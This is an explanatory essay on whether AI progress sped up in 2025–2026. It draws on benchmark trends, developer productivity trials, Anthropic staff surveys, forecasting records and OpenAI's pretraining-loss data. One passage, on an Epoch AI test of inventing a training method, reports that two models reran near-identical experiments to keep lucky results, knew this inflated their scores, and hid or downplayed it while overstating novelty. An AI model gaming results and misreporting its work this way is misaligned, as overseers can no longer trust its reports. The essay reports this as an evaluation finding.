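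Anthropic's faster pace since late 2025 appears with or without Mythos, on both the public index and the company's own, though the size of the speed-up could be anywhere from slight to nearly threefold. The 2024 speed-up has passed a stricter test, because Epoch AI chose its forecasting period beforehand and found the speed-up on three of four measures however it selected the models. The evidence for an industry-wide speed-up after October 2025 is much weaker. It consists of a ratio of 1.4 from one set of choices, and a steady index at Google DeepMind counts against it. Someone could test this claim on the next year of releases by fixing the breakpoint at October 2025 now and scoring every company's main public models under the same conditions.

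## Expert impressions of the pace

People who work with AI every day have opinions about how fast it is improving, which can look like evidence independent of any benchmark. Describing the mood in the spring of 2026, Todd wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, that Mythos Preview followed two months later, and that "it feels like an acceleration". After looking at benchmarks, revenue and staff surveys, Todd concluded that it was too early to tell whether progress had sped up.

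### How steady progress can feel sudden

People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, a habit called the availability heuristic. In a 1973 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman played people lists of 39 names, each with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of 99 listeners, 80 wrongly thought the famous group was larger.

People recall recent examples more easily. In a 1977 study, Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch asked rugby players to name the teams they had played that season. How well they remembered a game depended more on how many games they had played since than on how much time had passed. If memory for AI models works the same way, experts forget older models sooner when new ones come out more often. Suppose developers released eight important models in each of the last two years. To an expert who recalls only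 three from the first year but seven from the second, the pace would seem to have more than doubled.

People may also remember the older models as worse than they were. Michael Conway and Michael Ross (1984) studied students who took a study-skills course that didn't improve their grades. Afterward, the students remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, which made the course look effective. Someone who expects AI to improve quickly could misremember GPT-4 in the same way.

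A steady improvement can feel sudden for a practical reason too, because a model is of little use to someone until it succeeds often enough. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. Giving it to a model takes 15 minutes of instructions and checking, and each failure costs another 45 minutes of cleaning up before the person does the task by hand after all. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average saving in minutes is

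60 − 15 − (1 − p)(45 + 60) = 105p − 60

wherever the 60 minutes of hand work would otherwise have been necessary. A model that succeeds 45% of the time wastes about 13 minutes per task, and one that succeeds 55% of the time still wastes about 2. At 65% the model saves 8 minutes, and at 75% it saves 19. Each new model was better by the same ten points, but the user will remember the third as the one that changed everything. Many programmers have similar tasks and similar costs, so they may all have this experience in the same month. Their agreement would then be weak evidence that the models had started to improve faster.

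Impressions can also make progress look slower than it is. Todd notes that the faster trend on the ECI began in early 2024, just when people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall. No study seems to have tested any of these effects on judgments of AI progress, so nobody knows how large they are or whether together they make progress look faster or slower.

### The developer trial

The closest experiment tested programmers' impressions of how much AI helped them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, mostly bug fixes and new features that took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether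 they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result.

| Estimate | Change in completion time when AI was allowed |
| --- | --- |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
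| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39% more time, so its size is uncertain, but even the lower end contradicts the developers' belief that AI made them faster. They thought tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, when the measured figure was about 1.19, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

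The developers were otherwise fairly good at judging which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of around 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share prompting, waiting and reviewing. Some said working with AI took less effort. That might make work feel faster, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that it explained the result.

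The participants were experts working on code they knew well, in projects averaging more than a million lines, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the slowdown elsewhere. The trial shows that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up at all, even after many hours of using it. But it covers only one period, so it doesn't show that they misjudge how AI changes from one year to the next.

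METR (2026) tried to measure that change with a second trial, which began in August 2025 and involved 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. AI cut completion times by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both intervals included zero, ranging from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

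METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because the people and tasks that AI helped most were the most likely to be missing. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. Others ran several AI agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

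Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. The true saving is two hours in ten, or 20%. If the developer withholds two of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the trial measures a saving of one hour in eight, or 12.5%. As AI improves, developers have more reason to hold tasks back, so such trials can increasingly understate progress. METR still concluded that recent models speed developers up materially, but it couldn't say by how much.

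### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its staff how much AI increases their productivity, and the gains they report have risen quickly. Anthropic reported a gain of 50% in 2025. Todd gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and the last row is the informal figure that Cotra reported in November. The sample size for February comes from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The other two sample sizes come from METR (2026), which compared earlier surveys with a larger one of its own.

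| Date | Respondents | Reported productivity compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5 times |
| February 2026 (Opus 4.6) | 16 staff | 2 times (median), 2.5 times (mean) |
| April 2026 (Mythos Preview) | 130 people in a Slack poll | 4 times (geometric mean) |
| Autumn 2026 | Informal reports | About 12 times |

These figures aren't directly comparable, since the respondents and the type of average both changed. The February answers ranged from a 30% to a 700% gain, and dropping the highest would lower the mean from 2.5 to about 2.2. The blogger wunan quotes another Anthropic survey, of heavy users, with the same median of 2 but a mean above 3.

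It is also unclear what the respondents meant. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay published by Redwood Research, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about how it ran the April poll or what question it asked. "Four times as productive" could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. It could also mean that AI is worth as much to the company as having every employee think, write and hold meetings four times as fast, which is a much stronger claim.

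Suppose a researcher does seven hours of ordinary work, then spends one hour with AI building an interactive chart that would have taken 12 hours by hand. Without AI, the same work would have taken 19 hours, so the researcher seems to be 2.4 times as fast. But if the chart is only as valuable as two hours of ordinary work, the day produced nine hours' worth of value instead of eight, a gain of about 12%.

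In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, carried out between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. The median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Even these figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the developer trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents may not be typical.

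The February survey at Anthropic also asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic relied on the answers to argue that the model couldn't automate AI research. In May 2026, METR criticised this use of the survey in its review of the company's risk report. The lowest probability respondents could choose was "<50% chance", which covers everything from impossible to nearly even odds. Anthropic told respondents in the introduction that the survey was a main input for "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".

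Five of the 16 respondents at first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic followed up with them individually and then reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. METR objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It also doubted that staff could accurately judge AI's effect on their work, given the results of the developer trial. But METR thought the framing and the follow-ups might make the model look less capable. The same people could have overstated how much AI helped them while understating how close it was to replacing them.

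Todd reports that when Anthropic asked 18 researchers similar questions about Mythos Preview, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so within three months.

### Outside estimates

In spring 2026, Greenblatt put the true gain in researchers' labour at about 1.55 times, with low confidence, well below the 4 times in the April poll. Greenblatt's definition is the stronger one, in which every employee works faster at everything. A rough formula in the essay converts this gain, L, into a faster pace of AI progress:

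pace = ⅔ · L^0.55 + ⅓

The exponent is below 1 because researchers also need computing power for experiments, which the formula holds fixed. The final third is progress from larger training runs, which better research doesn't speed up.

| Gain in researchers' labour | Resulting pace of AI progress |
| --- | --- |
| 1.55 times (Greenblatt's estimate) | 1.2 times |
| 4 times (April poll) | 1.8 times |
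| 12 times (informal reports) | 2.9 times |

If AI help alone caused the 1.9-fold change in pace that METR later measured at Anthropic, this formula implies a labour gain of about 4.7 times. That is far above Greenblatt's estimate and far below 12. Cotra's calculation, which also allows for new ideas becoming harder to find, implies a gain of about 10 times, much closer to what staff report. The exponent in Greenblatt's formula is also a guess, and the essay calls values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. We therefore can't tell from the measured pace how much the staff exaggerate.

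Kwa's estimate that researchers' output has more than doubled starts from an eightfold rise in merged code, a measure with the advantage of not depending on anyone's feelings. If researchers used to spend half their time on other work, and each piece of code required a fixed amount of that work, even instant coding could only double their code output. The eightfold rise shows that other work doesn't limit output that strictly, provided that the new code is as useful as the old. A reader objected that teams may be testing more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

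### An inflated level and an inflated trend

If people always overstate AI's help by the same factor, their estimates are too high but still show the correct rate of growth. Dividing the February and April figures of 2 and 4 by 1.5, the factor from the developer trial, gives 1.3 and 2.7, which is still a doubling. The trend is inflated only if the factor grows. If it grew from 1.5 to 2.5, a true rise from 1.3 to 1.6 would look like a rise from 2 to 4.

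The factor could well have grown. As agents improve, people give them more low-value work that nobody would have done by hand, and this raises the speed they report more than the value. Todd also thinks that the people who use AI most were the most likely to answer the April poll. Even so, Todd accepts that the gain is growing rapidly, at a rate of about 16-fold a year, and mainly doubts its absolute size. (That rate matches a rise from February's mean of 2.5 to April's 4 in two months.)

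Taken at face value, the later figures show the gain growing more slowly. It doubled in the two months from February to April, then tripled over about seven months, which is equivalent to doubling roughly every four and a half months. Because the samples differ so much, this apparent slowdown may mean as little as the earlier burst.

METR's survey allows a somewhat better comparison, since the same people answered the same question about three dates. They estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. Misremembering could have lowered the first number and steepened the trend, as it did for Conway and Ross's students. But METR points out that 1.3 agrees with what people reported in earlier studies, which suggests that memory wasn't the main problem. METR hopes to survey the same people again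 to compare their forecasts with what they later report.

Even an accurate record of productivity wouldn't directly show how fast models improve. In the one-hour task example, success rates rose by ten points with each model, but the time saved went from zero to 8 minutes and then to 19.

### Forecasters who expected too little

Expert forecasts of AI progress were much too low on several well-known questions, whereas they should usually have been too high if experts tended to exaggerate progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores for June 2022. The forecasters expected a best score of 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and models reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they expected 57.1% and models reached 67.5%. Progress on resisting deliberately misleading images was slower than they expected.

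In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median date of 2030 for an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on other questions, said 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Cotra's forecast for 2026 is another frequently mentioned miss. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a post on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, explains that extending the 2019–2025 trend gave a longest time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40, because the recent pace might be faster. After the February result for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra judged the forecast far too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

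METR's November figure of 27 hours, measured on harder tasks, is much closer to the original forecast than to the revision, although the year isn't over. The revision changed the forecast more than fourfold because of a single result with a very wide margin of error, and so far it looks like an overcorrection.

Forecasters erred in both directions during the recent speed-up. Greenblatt had thought 8-hour horizons were plausible by August 2025, which was too optimistic, and then expected too little progress in 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up at Anthropic either.

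Low forecasts don't show that progress accelerated, because a forecaster can also underestimate a steady pace. If models gain 10 points every year and a forecaster always expects 6, every forecast is 4 points too low without any acceleration. The misses on MATH and MMLU occurred in 2022, two years before the bend in the ECI, so forecasters were already expecting too little at the old pace. Evidence of acceleration would be a group whose forecasts were about right for several years and then became too low, without any change in method. Epoch AI's comparison of curves applied this test to mechanical forecasts, but nobody seems to have a long enough record from the same human experts.

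People can also bring their forecasts forward without believing that progress has sped up. Greenblatt wrote that if the fourfold gain from Mythos were real, the expected wait for AI that fully automates coding would fall from 4 years to about 1.3. Almost all of that change would come from learning that AI was further along than Greenblatt had thought, rather than from expecting faster progress.

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics. The change matters to anyone who gave weight to Patel's earlier doubts, but people who already knew about the mathematical results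 shouldn't count it as further evidence of acceleration.

### When a judgment adds evidence

Expert judgment adds most when it draws on facts that the public measures don't include. METR's staff had such facts, from interviews with researchers and internal data, when they judged that AI help caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic. They had also seen more than outsiders when METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's models of July 2026 had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration, so its expectations probably didn't produce the finding. But the 1.9-fold estimate comes from the AECI, so citing both the index and METR's opinion of the pace partly counts the same scores twice.

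News coverage leads more experts to repeat the same measurement. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year before. Further down, the article explains that METR's estimate covers "well specified tasks". If a hundred experts read the article and then say in a survey that progress has sped up, their answers reflect one measurement, probably without its qualification. An engineer who had recorded which jobs a model failed at, and then retried them with each new release, would add new evidence.

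Forecasts can also add information if the question is precise enough to score. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a 2025 pilot study, asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. This would require a two-year period with as large a relative gain in "effective compute" as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute is the computing power that old methods would have needed to match a new model, so it reflects both extra computing power and better methods. The experts gave a median probability of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. If they learned that AI did better than people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%, so the two groups mostly disagree about whether AI will reach that level. Scoring the forecast will still take some judgment, because capability has no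 agreed unit and a panel of experts would have to decide which models perform equally well.

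## Tasks with checkable answers and tasks that need judgment

Benchmark designers prefer tasks with checkable answers because a computer can check a mathematical answer or run a program's tests in seconds. Judging open-ended work takes an expert's time, and two experts may disagree. Developers also prefer checkable tasks for training, because reinforcement learning requires determining which of a model's many attempts succeeded.

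Tests that grade a benchmark problem as passed or failed can also supply the reward in training, and developers can produce many similar problems that are graded the same way. Even if no answers leak and models really do get better at checkable tasks, an index made mostly of such tasks can speed up more than general ability does. Epoch AI found a speed-up but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

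The size of the distortion depends on how much of the gain from reinforcement learning carries over to judgment. In the table, every ability improves by 6 points a year at first. Reinforcement learning then adds 8 points a year on checkable tasks, which matches the two slopes Epoch AI found on the ECI.

| Share of the extra gain that carries over | Later pace on judgment tasks | Later pace of an index with 90% checkable tasks | Later pace of an index with 50% checkable tasks |
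| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 | 13.2 | 10 |
| A quarter | 8 | 13.4 | 11 |
| Half | 10 | 13.6 | 12 |
| All | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The mostly checkable index more than doubles its pace in every row, so its trend gives almost no information about which row is true. (A computer also grades WeirdML, the one measure in Epoch AI's study that kept a steady pace, so a checkable answer doesn't guarantee a speed-up.)

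METR's time horizon also leans toward tasks with checkable answers. In its note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) says that its tasks are all self-contained, whereas most human projects lasting months require collaboration. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, it called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 specifically "on verifiable tasks". METR based this judgment mainly on information from Anthropic and a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

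### Passing the tests and getting the code merged

Researchers can compare the two kinds of grading directly in software, because people can review the same code that the tests graded. In August 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but reviewers judged none of it ready to add to the projects without changes. The code that passed still needed an average of 26 minutes of work, on things like missing tests, documentation and formatting.

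METR later asked maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review AI-written solutions to SWE-bench problems. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), they rejected about half of those that had passed the tests, either for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions. Unlike human contributors, the models had no chance to revise their code after feedback, so some of the rejected solutions may have been close to acceptable.

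METR also found that the share of solutions maintainers would merge rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the share passing the tests, though it considered this only suggestive. A constant rejection rate would produce the same pattern. If the share passing the tests rises from 40% to 60% and maintainers always reject half of the passing solutions, the share they would merge rises from 20% to 30%. That is a gain of 10 points instead of 20, but both shares grow by half.

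Some newer benchmarks, such as FrontierCode 2.0, grade a change on whether a maintainer would merge it. The coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. METR's zero in 2025 and this 49.1% in 2026 should not be read as a trend, because the tasks, the graders and the standard all changed. Running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on FrontierCode would be a better comparison.

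### METR's judgment tasks

Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update included tasks that depend more on judgment. Newsroom America describes two of them, both relevant to automating AI research.

In the first, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs, none of which they considered useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, and rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if the bar is lower than usefulness, since a design can be sound but not worth the time to run.

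The change in rating is evidence that models are improving at this, and Kinniment and colleagues conclude that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks generally. It isn't evidence about whether progress is accelerating, because the ratings cover only two dates and are verbal grades, which only rank the models. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

In the second task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the dataset from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), which it had already used in September to evaluate Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short position texts, on subjects from ethics to voting systems. Its premise is that people who disagree about free will can often still agree on whether a particular objection is any good.

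People rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities. Centrality, for instance, is how important the point under attack is to the position, and strength is how well the attack succeeds. One position claims to derive an "ought" from an "is":

1. Aunt Dahlia thinks Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique objects that the argument's first premise already contains an "ought". Three human raters scored the critique's strength at 0, 0 and 0.1, because the premise only reports what somebody believes, but Claude Opus 4 scored it at 0.9. The better objection is to the second premise, which makes a moral claim by declaring all of that person's moral beliefs true. The raters gave a critique along those lines full marks for strength.

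One of the scoring rules compares critiques of the same position in pairs. If a model ranks a pair in the opposite order from the human rater, the penalty is the difference between the two human ratings. Otherwise the penalty is zero. The model's error is its average penalty over all the pairs. With human ratings of 1, 0.3 and 0, a model that swaps only the lower two gets a penalty of 0.3 on one of three pairs, for an error of 0.1. Swapping only the top two would give an error of about 0.23.

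Such a score measures agreement with particular people. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, far more than anyone else. Cooper and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could do well by recognising the style of writing, because critiques written by models tend to be weak and the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. A rising score could partly reflect better recognition of style.

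In the paper's experiments, models with greater general capability scored better, but letting a model reason at length before answering typically didn't help. If reasoning models caused the 2024 speed-up, this gives a weak reason to doubt that progress in judging arguments sped up as much. It is weak because the experiments covered only a few models, and a model that skips the reasoning step may still have benefited from the reinforcement learning that taught it to reason.

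### Inventing a training method

AI research involves both kinds of task. A computer can check whether a new training method raises a score, but choosing which method to try takes judgment. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of the whole process, in which models had to invent a training technique that improved on a strong existing one. The test compared their results with a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

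Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training down. When the methods ran for similar amounts of time, Sol's achieved 15% of the gain, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

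Both models tried to make their results look better by rerunning nearly identical experiments and keeping the lucky ones. Their records show they recognised that this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, Sol didn't mention them, and both write-ups exaggerated how new the methods were. A person therefore had to check everything, which removes much of the advantage of a task with a measurable result.

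Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably had the SDPO paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without identifying it as SDPO. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, so implementing a known idea was also difficult.

This improvement can't be treated as a trend in inventiveness, because the newer models had effectively seen the answer. A fair test needs a new human invention each time, and one invention may be much harder to match than another. Comparing results across inventions therefore raises the same problem as joining old benchmarks to new ones, with only a single task on each side. Owen and Bye think recent models do far better than models from a year ago would have done, and Epoch AI plans to repeat the exercise with other papers.

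The Princeton evaluation project CRUX instead gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on, and had those researchers grade the agents' papers. The agents managed the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) notes that CRUX's members recorded their predictions before the runs, a useful precaution when the result depends on human opinion.

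### A lower level or a slower pace

These results all suggest that models are weaker on tasks where success is hard to check. Models could still be improving just as fast on those tasks as on checkable ones, or have sped up by just as much, even if their judgment is years behind.

The best data on everyday research work come from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how agents perform in the company's own research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of trained models. So some of the weak spots are in programming. Real programming work can be much harder for models than benchmark problems, even though a computer can test the code in both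 cases.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used the data from OpenAI and similar data from Google to argue that benchmark trends are badly misleading. ECI scores, converted into time horizons, implied that the best models of 1 September 2026 would complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. That time horizon is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, so the internal estimate must be about 12 minutes.

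However, the 26.7 hours is a very high extrapolation. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is for a 50% success rate, and 80% horizons have usually been about a fifth as long, which would be roughly 5.4 hours. OpenAI's 12 minutes would be 27 times shorter than that. This is still a very large gap, and close to the 33-fold gap Naam found when comparing the same models on both measures.

Naam discusses the objection that impossible tasks could explain some of it. If 15% of the tasks employees assign are impossible regardless of length, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's success curve with a β of 1, this alone makes the 80% horizon four times shorter. The doubling time doesn't change as long as the share of impossible tasks stays the same.

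Naam's claim about the pace is more relevant here. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. But the record covers only four months and starts long after the first reasoning models, so it can't show whether progress on this work sped up in 2024. The tasks may also have changed. If employees give better agents harder assignments of the same length, the success rate can stay flat while the agents improve.

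No published measure of unstructured work seems to cover even two years with the same tasks and grading standard. The rated arguments could supply one with fairly little work, because the human ratings already exist. Anyone could run the 2023 and 2024 models that are still available on these arguments and see whether the rate of improvement changed. The newest models might have seen the dataset in training, so a set of unpublished critiques would be needed as a check.

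### Whether the gains carry over

Some evidence suggests that gains on checkable tasks spread to other work. More capable models rank philosophical critiques better, and METR's staff gave higher ratings to evaluations designed by newer models. The company Prime Intellect had agents look for ways to improve model training and found large gaps between models at every stage. The models differed in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results, all of which require judgment, though the task had a measurable goal. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked all resembled published ones.

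There are also signs that skill at tasks with checkable answers doesn't always carry over to tasks that need judgment. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. But on a separate, open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

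The favourable evidence shows that judgment is improving, but not that its improvement has sped up. In the first row of the table at the start of this section, judgment improves by 6 points a year even though nothing carries over from reinforcement learning. Newer models would still be better at everything, because better pretraining helps with both kinds of task.

Comparing models with similar pretraining but different amounts of reinforcement learning would separate the two explanations. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 are a good pair, since they had almost the same pretraining loss but o1 scored 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's index. If graders who didn't know which model had produced which answer also found o1 much better at judging arguments or planning research, that would be direct evidence that the gains carry over to tasks that need judgment. If they rated the two about equally, the 2024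 speed-up would look more like a speed-up in work that developers can train models to do with automatic grading.

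## Evidence from outside benchmarks: prediction loss and revenue

Benchmark trends depend on which tasks people choose and how they grade them, a problem that pretraining loss and revenue avoid. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text before its developer trains it to do anything else, and revenue measures what customers pay. Neither is about to reach a limit. A developer can also measure loss on the same text for years, so it doesn't have to join results from old tests to results from new ones.

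### How to calculate the loss

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate prediction loss, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". At each step, the model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose it gives "really" 10%, "like" 50% and "chocolate" 5%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.00, and their average, 2.00, is the loss, also called log-perplexity. A better model that gave the same words 20%, 60% and 10% would have a loss of 1.47.

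Prediction loss has a floor, because nobody can predict with certainty what a writer or programmer will type next. Loss would fall more slowly as models got close to the floor, so the floor could hide a speed-up in progress but couldn't create the appearance of one.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that other techniques mostly put that intelligence to use. Pachocki wants developers to compare their models' prediction losses and use them in shared safety standards.

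### OpenAI's thirteen models

Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of code from the company's codebase, which OpenAI keeps out of training. The table uses the figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
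| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two joined lines to these losses for METR, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now says the new pace is four to ten times the old one, depending on how the trend is fitted.

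The ratio is so high partly because the early trend was slow, and that trend wasn't steady. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Epoch AI dates to March 2022 and March 2023. At 0.022 a year, the early trend line falls only about 0.09 over the whole period from GPT-3.5 to February 2026. Nearly all of the early improvement therefore seems to have come in the first year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2, which came almost three years after GPT-4, was little better on this measure.

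The 2026 pace is about twice as fast as in that first year and much more than seven times as fast as in the flat stretch after GPT-4. The first year is a weak baseline because it includes only two models, but it shows that OpenAI's loss had fallen quickly before.

GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, is an exception to the flat stretch. Mowshowitz notes that its loss was similar to GPT-5.5's, which came out in 2026. So some of the 2026 improvement only brought OpenAI back to a loss it had reached a year earlier. A line through only the record-setting models would fall more steeply before 2026, which would make the bend look smaller.

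### Ways the measurement could bend the curve

A change of tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, can distort the trend. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and GPT-4's losses on them add up to 910, an average of 0.91 per token. If the new one cuts the same file into 950 longer tokens, an equally good model's losses still add up to 910, but they average 0.96. A later model would have to improve by 5% to reach 0.91 on the chart.

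An uncorrected switch of that size would hide an improvement of about 0.05. Adding it back would raise the old pace to roughly 0.035 a year and lower the ratio from 7 to about 4.5. The switch wouldn't explain why the loss fell so fast in 2026, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

The choice of test text is harder to correct for. A model's loss on code can fall because the model got better at prediction in general, or because its developer put more code into the training data. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared models trained on different collections of text by their answers to benchmark questions instead of by loss, and accepted the extra noise. OpenAI presumably changed its training data many times between GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.2, so its series has the problem that Patel and Han avoided.

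The philosopher Toby Ord raised this objection to OpenAI's chart. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found some evidence against it by calculating the losses of 19 open-weight models on three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), all written after the models' training data ended. The models' losses on the three mixtures were strongly correlated, and Ivanov's main result barely depended on which one was used. If the amount of code in training mattered a great deal, losses on code should have diverged from losses on web pages.

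These are other companies' models, though, and public code isn't OpenAI's code. OpenAI's newer training data could be unusually similar to its own codebase in style or in the libraries used. Age could also matter, because the training data of a 2022 model can't include a library written in 2025. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the curve is an artifact but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. OpenAI could run a simple check by publishing the same models' losses on recent web pages and on other companies' code.

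### Larger runs, better data and better methods

The bend could also be real without research having sped up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and then used computing power that had grown in the meantime. gw thinks Cotra and colleagues should have included this explanation and calls it "the null hypothesis to beat".

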